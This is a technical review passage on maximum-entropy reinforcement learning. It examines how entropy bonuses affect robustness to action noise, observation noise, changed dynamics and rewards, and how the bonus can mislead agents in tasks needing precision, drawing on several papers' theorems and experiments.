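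An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know in advance which actions are viable, so designers usually subtract a penalty p for failure instead of forbidding it. A large enough finite penalty gives exactly the constrained solution without entropy, but no finite penalty does so with entropy, because the soft policy gives every action some probability. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough p still keeps the probability of every action that leaves the viable states below any chosen limit, and brings the policy as close as desired to the constrained one. This holds because raising p lowers the soft values of fatal actions without limit, while the values of viable actions have a lower bound that doesn't depend on p.

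A finite penalty is enough if the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, which the paper calls the mode of the policy. Once every fatal action has a probability below 1/|A|, the most likely action must be viable. The paper adds that penalties above a finite threshold recover the constrained policy's mode exactly. That follows if the constrained policy has a single most likely action in each state, but if several actions tie, the penalty could change which one is chosen.

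The necessary penalty grows with the temperature α. Suppose an agent makes one decision between two safe actions worth 0 and one fatal action. Keeping the fatal action's probability down to 0.1% requires a penalty of 6.2 at α = 1 and 31 at α = 5. The penalty must also be larger if the failure comes long after the fatal action, because discounting reduces its effect on the decision. With a delay of 50 steps and γ = 0.95, that reduction is a factor of 13.

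The entropy bonus can even reward failure. In one of the paper's grid worlds, an agent that falls off the cliff stays there with four available actions and receives no further negative rewards. It collects an entropy bonus of α log 4 per step, for a discounted total of 27.7α at γ = 0.95, the same as it would collect at the goal. Without a penalty for falling, the cliff would be as attractive as the goal. Ending the episode at failure removes this bonus.

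### Tests with action noise

In the paper's fenced-cliff experiment, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid and must reach the right-hand column, receiving a reward of −1 for each step. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row are the cliff, and a fence removes the actions that lead into it. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely route runs further from the cliff and takes longer. An agent that maximises entropy alone heads from the left side to the top-left corner and stays away from the goal.

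Massiani and colleagues then trained soft actor-critic at fixed temperatures on two simulated robots, without external noise. One was a pendulum that received more reward for leaning towards 40°, an angle it could not hold, and it failed if it reached 90°. The other was Hopper, a one-legged robot that failed if it lost its posture. At test time, the agents took their most likely actions, and the environment added uniform noise of up to ±ε. The table shows the share of episodes without failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 episodes each.

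| Temperature α | Pendulum, ε = 1 | Pendulum, ε = 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ε = 0.5 | Hopper, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The largest noise in each case is as strong as the agent's strongest action, so the improvement is substantial. The explanation fits the pendulum well, because agents trained at higher temperatures stood more upright. The Hopper results are harder to interpret because they varied widely between training runs, and because some agents trained at high temperatures learned to stand still, which counts as a success here. Agents trained at the highest temperatures also failed more often than those trained at lower temperatures when there was no noise.

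A designer who knows what the noise looks like can specify it directly. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two such worst-case problems. In one, there is a fixed probability that an adversary replaces the chosen action. In the other, the adversary adds a perturbation to the action. With entropy, the designer has to test how much action noise a given α protects against.

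### Noisy observations of chaotic systems

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) tested observation noise in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents controlled two chaotic systems, the three-variable Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes patterns such as unstable flame fronts. They measured the rate of excess risk,

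(J_noisy − J_clean) / J_clean

where J is the expected discounted cost with and without observation noise. A policy whose cost rises from 10 to 13 has a rate of 0.3.

The experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, to train ten models at each of five entropy weights, including zero. Training had no observation noise, and testing used three noise levels. On the Lorenz system, the excess risk fell as the entropy weight rose. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, it fell up to an intermediate weight and then rose again, most clearly at the highest weight.

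A poor policy can look robust by this measure. If noise raises a policy's cost from 20 to 22, its rate is only 0.1, even though its cost is higher than the earlier policy's both with and without noise.

The entropy weight fell to zero over the first quarter of training, and every agent then optimised the same ordinary objective. The theorems about soft policies therefore don't apply to the finished agents, and option counting can't directly explain the result either. If early entropy made a lasting difference, it must have led training to a different solution.

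### Flat minima and Fisher information

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that entropy leads training to flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights hardly change the cost. They cite *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), in which Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues varied the randomness of policies for three simulated robots. In Hopper and Walker, more random policies made the objective smoother, and the best learning rate was ten times higher at the highest randomness than at the lowest. In HalfCheetah, randomness barely affected the objective's shape.

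Those experiments measured how easily a policy trains, not whether it tolerates noise. Some of the smoothness is also a property of the objective rather than the solution. For one poor Hopper policy, about 85% of the sampled directions curved downwards when it acted deterministically. With the same weights and much more random actions, nearly all the curvature was too small to distinguish from sampling error. Deploying that policy without the randomness would bring the curvature back.

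Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for the effect in their own models using two measures. The first was the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices, which limits how fast the agent's average action can change with its observation. This product broadly followed the excess risk, falling as entropy increased on Lorenz and rising again at high entropy on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. The second was the trace of the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to the weights. The less robust models had more states with very large traces.

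For the Gaussian policies in this study, the trace in a given state is

Σᵢ ‖∇μᵢ‖² / σᵢ²

where μᵢ is the average of action component i, σᵢ its standard deviation, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. Doubling every σᵢ cuts the trace to a quarter even if the average action is unchanged. A low trace can therefore mean a flatter solution or just a more random policy. The evidence is also correlational, since the researchers varied entropy and measured everything else. I find the layer sizes more persuasive, because they bear directly on how a disturbed observation changes the action.

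Lee and Yoon (2025) intervened on flatness itself in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each update at approximately the worst nearby setting of the weights. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the actions, agents kept the following shares of their noise-free return:

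| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Flatness-seeking PPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 31% | 76% |
| Hopper | 46% | 61% |
| Walker2d | 12% | 40% |

This is good evidence that seeking flat solutions helps against action noise. But the optimiser produced the flatness, so the experiment doesn't show whether entropy produces enough of it to help.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the return stays the same for every weight change up to size E, and concludes that it also stays the same for every action change up to about ‖J‖E, where J describes how the average action responds to the weights. The proof covers only action changes that some weight change can produce. If the weights can shift a robot's left motor but not its right, flatness implies nothing about errors in the right one. A single weight change also shifts the actions in all states together, whereas noise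 can change direction from one moment to the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adapts the same proof to errors in the reward.

### Planning with an unreliable sensor

An earlier result comes from planning, where the agent has a model of its sensors and maintains a belief, a probability for each possible state. *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* (Delecki, Wray and colleagues, 2024) takes a standard planner that computes values at a selection of beliefs and replaces its maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp. The paper tests the resulting policies in environments that differ from the model.

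In the Tiger problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening its door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives 10, and listening gives −1. In the model, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After two matching sounds, the agent is 97% sure of the tiger's position, and opening the other door has an expected reward of 6.7. If the true accuracy is 70%, the agent should be only 84% sure after the same two sounds, and the expected reward is −7.1.

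| True listening accuracy | Largest gain in mean return from entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.6 | 22.6 |

Delecki and colleagues explain that the regularised policy relies less on its observations, which helps when they are less accurate than the model assumes but not when they are more accurate. The difference in penalties probably helps too. At a temperature of about 1, where the gains appeared, the policy often listens more than it needs to because the penalty for listening is small, but it rarely opens a door much too early because the expected penalty is large.

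They also planned for a grid with no slipping and tested with slip probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A slip leaves the agent where it was, so it can misjudge its position and later move into a failure cell. The ordinary planner always took a narrow passage, while the regularised one sometimes went around it. The regularised planner's largest gains at the three slip probabilities were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.06, in a task where reaching the goal earns 1. All of these figures are the best of 30 temperatures, chosen after seeing the test results, so they are somewhat optimistic. The useful temperature in the grid was about 0.02, a fiftieth of the value in the Tiger problem.

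Delecki and colleagues left the theory to future work. Later research gave soft agents explicit protection against bad observations. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) trains soft actor-critic against an adversary that perturbs the agent's observations. Cui and colleagues report that their agent, which plans for the worst dynamics near the nominal ones, beat plain soft actor-critic at every tested level of Gaussian observation noise on a robot-arm task. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that even mild observation noise during training badly impaired soft actor-critic on two difficult movement tasks, so the entropy bonus does not make training immune to such noise.

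### What can be proved about observation noise

Eysenbach and Levine's guarantees concern rewards and dynamics, and assume that the agent sees the true state. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that the dynamics result might extend to hidden states if beliefs replace states, but this would need a new robust set defined over beliefs.

A general bound does exist for policies of any kind. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves that disturbed observations can lower a policy's return by at most

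2 (1 + γ/(1−γ)²) r_max D

Here r_max is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any permitted disturbed version of it. The theorem covers only disturbances of limited size, which excludes Gaussian noise. But if the agent has no memory and the noise is independent at each step, the agent behaves exactly as if it saw the true state and followed a policy averaged over the noise. The same bound then holds with the largest distance in each state replaced by the distance averaged over the noise.

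There seems to be no published version specific to maximum-entropy policies, but the smoothness result for biased rewards supplies one. If a disturbance changes no soft action value by more than ΔQ, then D is at most ΔQ/(2α), and the loss is at most

(1 + γ/(1−γ)²) r_max ΔQ/α

A higher temperature improves this bound as long as ΔQ doesn't grow in proportion.

Continuous actions give a similar picture. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) restates the general bound with a KL divergence, and *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) applies that form to Gaussian policies with a fixed variance. If the average action changes by at most L per unit of observation, a disturbance of size d costs at most

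(1 + γ/(1−γ)²) r_max L d/σ

A policy can therefore tolerate observation noise by responding smoothly (small L) or by acting randomly (large σ), and entropy during training could affect both.

But the constant makes the bound nearly useless for long tasks. At γ = 0.99 the constant is 9,901, while no disturbance can reduce the return by more than 200 r_max, so the bound is informative only if the noise shifts the average action by less than 2% of the policy's standard deviation. The bound also limits only the loss relative to the policy's own noise-free return. A policy that ignores its observations has no loss by this measure, even if its return is low. If the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, as in Massiani and colleagues' tests, σ is zero and the bound provides no guarantee.

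## What experiments show, and what entropy costs

In most published experiments, agents trained with an entropy bonus cope better when the dynamics or the reward changes. Few of these experiments test the theorems, because they usually change the environment in ways not covered by the proofs and train on the ordinary task reward instead of the pessimistic one. They mostly support the older intuition that an agent with varied behaviour has more ways to recover. The bonus also reduces task performance, by an amount that can be tiny when there are a few distinct actions and large when a task needs precise control.

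### Heavier robots, blocked routes and a moved hole

Eysenbach and Levine trained soft actor-critic on simulated walking and running robots, then tested it on robots with different masses. They compared it with DDPG, an older algorithm without an entropy bonus, and with Tessler and colleagues' two methods of training against an adversary. Each result for soft actor-critic is an average over 30 test episodes and five training runs. With a large entropy weight, soft actor-critic did at least as well as the adversarial methods, which were designed for robustness.

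Soft actor-critic differs from those methods in more than entropy, so Eysenbach and Levine also tried improving them. Larger networks, a second value network and more exploration noise made little difference overall. On Hopper, however, one of the robust methods performed best of all at high masses once it had larger networks. The second value network generally made results worse, perhaps because it weakened the adversary during training. Comparing soft actor-critic with a large entropy weight to the same algorithm with a weight of 0.0001 isolates the effect of entropy better. Eysenbach and Levine conclude from their analysis and experiments that only relatively large weights bring robustness.

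Their other tests used robot arms:

| Task | Change at test time | Entropy weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck to a goal | Three blocks across the direct route | 0.01 and 0.00001 | The soft agent often went round the blocks; the other almost always hit them |
| Pushing a puck to a goal | Puck jumps in a random direction after 20 steps | Several | Only the agent with the largest weight coped with large jumps |
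| Pressing a button | Button appears to have moved | 10 and practically zero | The soft agent did better |
| Inserting a peg | Hole moves to the worst place that a search could find | Not given | Only the soft agent coped with shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm |

In the peg task, both agents succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small and failed when it was larger than 2 cm. This is the closest of the four to a worst-case test, because the search selected a shift separately for each agent to make it fail.

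In the main text, Eysenbach and Levine name TD3, a different algorithm with no entropy bonus, as the comparison for the pushing and button tasks. But according to the appendix, they ran the same soft actor-critic code with a negligible entropy weight. If the appendix is correct, these comparisons do isolate the effect of entropy. The appendix also says that the button only appeared to move, because the researchers shifted the robot's observations, so that test measures robustness to a constant observation error, not to changed dynamics.

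The position of an obstacle matters as much as the variety in the agent's behavior. If an obstacle blocks one of two equally good routes at random, an agent that always takes the same route succeeds half the time, and so does an agent that chooses by coin flip. If the obstacle always blocks the first agent's usual route, that agent never succeeds, while the second still succeeds half the time. In the pushing task, the blocks lay roughly midway between the puck and the goal, where an agent taking the direct route would hit them.

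### How far these tests bear on Theorem 4.2

None of the physical changes in these tests lies in the robust set of Theorem 4.2, even after restoring the missing budget. The theorem requires the next state to have finite entropy, but the simulators are deterministic, and a continuous state that is known with certainty has an entropy of minus infinity. A heavier robot also ends each step in a slightly different state, which had zero probability in training, so the change requires an infinite budget. Adding a little noise to the simulator would make the entropy finite, but a change that shifted the next state without also making it noisier would still have an infinite penalty.

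The rewards don't match the theorem either. Eysenbach and Levine don't mention the pessimistic reward when they describe the experiments. In the pushing task, the standard reward is a sum of negative distances and control costs, so its logarithm is undefined unless the designer adds a constant.

The benefit could come from acting randomly at test time or from having seen more situations in training. An agent with almost no entropy bonus soon stops exploring, so its network learns little about states off its usual route. One way to separate the two explanations is to have the soft agent take only its most likely actions during testing. Massiani and colleagues did this for action noise, and the benefit remained.

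A navigation task tested whether any kind of randomness would be enough. The agent had to pass between penalized regions and then cross open space, where a new L-shaped obstacle appeared at test time. The soft agent acted almost deterministically near the penalized regions and more randomly afterwards, and it often got around the obstacle. Adding Gaussian noise to the ordinary agent's actions also let it get around the obstacle, but the noise pushed it into the penalized regions on the way.

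Cao and colleagues make a similar comparison in experiments on controlling a network of queues and on market making, where a trader continually offers to buy and sell. Under changed dynamics, their entropy-regularised policies did better than both greedy policies and ε-greedy ones, which take a random action with a fixed probability. Since the ε-greedy policies also randomise, their poorer results suggest that it matters where the agent does so. This is what we would expect from the soft policy, which randomises most where the action values are close.

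### Tests with changed rewards

To test their reward theorem, Eysenbach and Levine scored agents on four standard control tasks under the worst-case reward, r(s,a) − log π(a|s). Soft actor-critic and an ordinary algorithm, SVG-0, both earned high returns on the original reward, but only soft actor-critic did well on the worst-case reward. Soft actor-critic also beat fictitious play, which trains the agent against an adversarially chosen reward at every update.

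This result follows almost directly from the definitions. The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the test score is the return plus the entropy, which is the kind of objective soft actor-critic maximises. Suppose two Gaussian policies for a robot with six motors earn the same return over 1,000 steps, but each motor's action has a standard deviation of 0.5 under one policy and 0.01 under the other. The more random policy scores about 23,500 higher on the adversarial reward. The experiment shows that the algorithm optimises its objective, but it adds no evidence about rewards a designer might specify by mistake.

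Husain and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error. They trained soft actor-critic on an altered reward and measured its return on the true one over 1,000 episodes. In the Pendulum task, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, and the highest possible true reward is zero. Whenever the true reward was −5 or lower, they added a random amount with mean 5 and variance 0.1. A pendulum hanging straight down then earned about −4.9 per step instead of −9.9, and a state with a true reward of −5.01 earned about −0.01, close to the maximum true reward. In HalfCheetah, they added about 3 whenever the true reward was zero or negative.

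In both tasks, some entropy gave a better true return than none, but too much lowered the return, at a weight of 1 on Pendulum and 2.5 on HalfCheetah. These alterations only raise the reward above its true value, so they lie outside the KL robust set at every temperature unless the adversary has a budget. The experiment is useful because it tests an error that the basic guarantee does not cover.

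Husain and colleagues changed only the entropy weight, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between different algorithms. But the experiment has no matching agents trained on the true reward. Entropy also helps soft actor-critic explore, so an agent without it might have done worse on the true reward too. If the benefit were just as large with the true reward, the experiment would provide no evidence of robustness to wrong rewards.

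### Large walls and scattered obstacles

In the most careful comparison, Ashlag and colleagues trained agents with no entropy bonus, a policy-entropy bonus, or a state-entropy bonus. All agents in each task used the same base algorithm. For each kind of entropy, they chose the largest weight that reduced the return in the unchanged environment by less than 5%. They trained 25 agents of each type and tested each agent for 200 episodes.

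In the MiniGrid task, an agent crosses an empty 8 × 8 grid to a goal in the opposite corner and earns a reward only when it arrives. The researchers then changed the grid in three ways:

| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| A long vertical wall in a random column | State entropy did clearly better than policy entropy or no bonus |
| Seven single blocks in random places | Both kinds of entropy helped; policy entropy was slightly ahead |
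| The goal moves to a random cell | Policy entropy helped; state entropy helped more |

A simplified calculation suggests why the size of the obstacle matters. Suppose an agent without memory tries to move forward but steps sideways with probability 0.1. If a single block is in its way, it gets past after ten steps on average, while an agent that never steps sideways stays stuck. If the obstacle is a wall whose ends are each three cells away, the agent needs nine random sidesteps on average, or about 90 steps. Policy entropy produces this kind of small random movement. State entropy rewards the agent for spreading its visits across the grid, so it is more likely to have learned a route that avoids the wall.

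A wall, like the pallet in the warehouse, lies outside both the set in Theorem 4.2 and the state-entropy set. The moved goal is closer to what Ashlag and colleagues proved. In a grid of 36 cells at α = 1, moving a reward of 1 from one cell to another requires a budget of only 0.03 per step.

Even so, the guarantee is uninformative here. If the agent earns 0.1 per step on average and the entropy of its visits is 0.5 below the maximum, the guaranteed average reward is −0.43, although no reward in the task is negative. Changing the temperature cannot raise the guarantee above zero. The agents therefore do much better with moved goals than the theorem guarantees.

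Ashlag and colleagues repeated the pushing task with blocks in the way, and again state entropy was substantially more robust than policy entropy. They describe policy entropy as spreading actions around a single dominant route, which a large obstacle can block entirely. But Eysenbach and Levine's soft agent used many routes in the same basic task. The two groups used different algorithms, block placements and rules for choosing the entropy weight, so both accounts may be right, each for its own agents. At the least, a policy-entropy bonus does not reliably produce several distinct routes.

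The state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two effects, the researchers continued training these agents for two million steps with state entropy alone. Policy entropy fell sharply, but the agents kept nearly all their robustness. This is good evidence that the variety of states was responsible for the robustness, although policy entropy may have helped the agents find that behaviour initially.

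State entropy was less reliable when the researchers estimated it from only a few trajectories, and it could leave the agent less robust than policy entropy did. An agent scored on a single trajectory can maximise its apparent state entropy without varying its behaviour, by always following the same long, winding route. Performance in the unchanged environment stayed much the same, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the lower robustness.

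### How quickly the cost falls

The general bound on the return that an agent gives up for entropy is proportional to α. Müller and Cayci obtain their exponential rate by treating 1/α as time. The soft policy at temperature α is the policy that a continuous version of natural policy gradient, a standard learning method, reaches at time 1/α when it starts from the reference policy and maximises the ordinary return. Along this path, the probability of an action changes at the rate

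π(a|s) A(s,a)

where A(s,a) is the ordinary advantage of the action under the current policy. Once the advantage of a worse action settles below zero, its probability decays exponentially.

Let Δ be the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best action in its state, measured in discounted return. For α of at most 1, their upper bound on the loss in return is

(2‖r‖/(1−γ)²) × (1/α)^c × exp(−Δ(1/α − 1))

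where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute reward and c is the discounted KL divergence from an optimal policy to the reference. The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, under a technical assumption, and requires a reference policy that gives every action some probability.

The exponential rate is correct, but the constants are large. In the repeated choice between rewards of 2 and 1 with γ = 0.9, Δ is 1 and c is 6.93. The exponential bound is tighter than the linear one only when α is below about 0.03, where the true loss is already less than one part in a trillion. At practical temperatures, the theorem is more useful for explaining why the loss falls so fast than for calculating it.

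The same analysis shows that an agent can keep some variety without lowering its expected return. As the temperature α approaches zero, the soft policy approaches the optimal policy closest to the reference. If the reference is uniform and two routes are exactly equally good, the agent keeps using both and so remains harder to block. If one route is even slightly better, the agent abandons the other at a low enough temperature and loses this benefit.

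With continuous actions, there is usually no gap Δ, because an action very close to the best one is almost as good. Suppose the reward for a single action a is −ka², where k sets how quickly the reward falls away from the best action at zero. The soft policy is then a normal distribution with variance α/(2k), and its expected loss is α/2 for any k, so the loss is proportional to the temperature α. A robot with six such motors has an expected loss of 0.6 per step at α = 0.2, and reducing the temperature to a tenth reduces the loss only to a tenth.

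### How the bonus can lead an agent astray

The losses described so far come from small mistakes around the right action. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a more serious problem, in which the entropy bonus makes the agent prefer the wrong course altogether. The agent gets little bonus in a state where only a few precise actions work, but a lot in a hopeless state where all actions are equally bad.

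In the example, the agent chooses an action between −1 and 1 at each step. In the first state, any negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An ordinary agent chooses the good state and then an action near zero.

| | Good state | Bad state |
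|---|---|---|
| Reward under the soft policy | 1 | −1 |
| Entropy of the soft policy | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Soft value at α = 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| Soft value at α = 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 |

At α = 1, the entropy difference contributes log 10 = 2.30, which is more than the reward difference of 2, so the soft agent prefers the bad state. The preference reverses when the temperature α is below 0.87. More data or better exploration would not help at α = 1, because the agent has correctly solved the soft problem.

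Zhang and colleagues' soft values imply that, with γ = 0.99, the exact soft policy chooses the bad state with probability 0.57. This is a milder failure than they describe when they write that the optimal soft policy leads almost every trajectory to the bad outcome. Soft actor-critic does worse than the exact policy because it uses a Gaussian policy, which fits the sharp edges of the good interval poorly. With the policies it learned, the values of heading for the good and bad states were about −1.70 and −0.49, which raises the probability of choosing the bad state to 0.77. An agent that always takes its most likely action would choose the bad state every time.

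The paper's main theorem generalises the example to any state s in any task with continuous actions. The construction inserts a new state between s and each possible next state. Each new state has two intervals of actions, one that continues to the original next state and one that ends the episode with a chosen reward. Changing the intervals' widths and the final reward can give the new state any soft value. These values determine how strongly the soft agent favours each action in s, so the task's designer can produce any soft policy in s.

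The construction leaves the soft value of s unchanged, so the soft policy stays the same in the other original states. It also leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged, because an agent that ignores entropy always continues, and an extra reward compensates for the delay. Zhang and colleagues repeat the construction in every state and conclude that the gap between the soft policy and the best policy can be as large as the gap between the worst policy and the best.

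This is consistent with the general bound on the loss, which applies only to a finite number of actions. With continuous actions, the interval that continues can be as narrow as the construction needs. In the example, misleading the agent at α = 0.2 would require shrinking the good interval to less than 1/22,000 of the action range, unless the rewards were closer together. The theorem proves that such tasks exist but does not show how common they are.

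Moderate precision across several action dimensions can have the same effect. Suppose a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, must keep the speed of each rotor within a tenth of its range to stay on course. Its policy then has 4 × log 10 = 9.2 less entropy at each step than in a state where no choice of rotor speeds helps. At α = 0.2, this difference is equivalent to 1.84 in reward per step.

### Control tasks that need precision

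Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, on six control tasks with five training runs each. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better at Hopper, balancing a two-link arm and getting around a wall. It learned to fly a simplified quadrotor with two rotors fixed, but always failed when it had to control all four.

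The reward subtracts a tilting penalty and five times the quadrotor's distance from a moving target. An entropy gain of 1.84 would therefore offset being 0.37 units further from the target. This is enough to make a mediocre position look acceptable, but not to justify an ever-growing error.

Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, including how they reuse old data and how they update the policy. To isolate entropy's effect, the researchers trained a second value network alongside the usual one, on the same data but without the entropy bonus. At a critical moment in the vehicle task, the network without the bonus gave high values only to a small range of actions that braked and steered back towards the track. The usual network, whose soft values include the bonus, favoured an action that took the vehicle further off course.

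Zhang and colleagues then changed soft actor-critic to rely on the second network wherever the two networks disagreed strongly, which improved its control of both the vehicle and the quadrotor. Because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, this result is stronger evidence against the entropy bonus than the comparison with PPO. They do not propose the change as a practical method, because checking for disagreement across all actions is unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

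The same distortion helped in the tasks where soft actor-critic did better. In Hopper, the robot learned from the soft values to lean forward, which looked worse than standing steadily at that stage of training but led to faster hopping later. In the navigation task, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because it stopped exploring too soon. An agent could benefit from entropy early in training and still suffer from it later.

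These experiments measure performance in the training environment, so they do not show whether the misled agents were at least more robust. The agents were misled because they prefer states where their choice of action matters less, which is also what kept the high-temperature agent away from the cliff in the example with action noise. Whether this preference protects an agent or makes it fail depends on how much reward those states offer.

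### Choosing and tuning the temperature

Massiani and colleagues call the temperature "a tunable robustness parameter" for problems with safety constraints. In practice, the designer must trade robustness against return and stable learning. *Universal Stabilization for Maximum Entropy Optimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists suboptimal policies and unstable value updates among the persistent difficulties of adding entropy to the reward.

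One option is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) analyses this for a continuous-time learning method. At a fixed temperature, learning converges exponentially fast, but to the solution of the soft problem. If the temperature falls at a suitable rate, the agent approaches the ordinary optimum. Its error then shrinks in proportion to 1/S for discrete actions, where S is the training time, or 1/√S for general actions under further conditions. Lowering the temperature to zero means the agent no longer gives up reward for entropy, but it also removes the guaranteed protection against lower rewards. Ashlag and colleagues also lower the weight on state entropy during training, but stop above zero.

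Another option is to let soft actor-critic tune α automatically towards a target entropy. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that the target sets a minimum size for the robust set. But in the corrected reward theorem, that size depends on α, and the α that achieves a given entropy depends on the task. With two actions whose values differ by 1, an entropy of 0.3 requires α = 0.43, and the adversary can lower the better action's reward by at most 0.30. If the values differ by 0.1, the same entropy requires α = 0.043, and the limit falls to 0.030. The protection therefore scales with the differences between action values, not with the size of the error the designer is worried about.

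A common default entropy target is −1 per action dimension. For a motor whose commands range from −1 to 1, a Gaussian policy with this entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The agent then practises recovering only from fairly small disturbances, unless the importance of precision varies enough between states that the agent acts much more randomly in some of them.

Automatic temperature tuning did not solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues found. It improved soft actor-critic in only some of the tasks that need precision, and the tuned agent still did not surpass PPO. The method uses one temperature for every state, so it cannot lower the entropy bonus only in the states where precision matters.

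Ashlag and colleagues chose the largest entropy weight that reduced the normal return by less than 5%. This rule puts an explicit limit on the lost return but does not measure how much protection the agent gains. In their pushing task, more state entropy improved performance around the obstacle until the gains levelled off. A designer can find that point only by testing the agent in changed environments.
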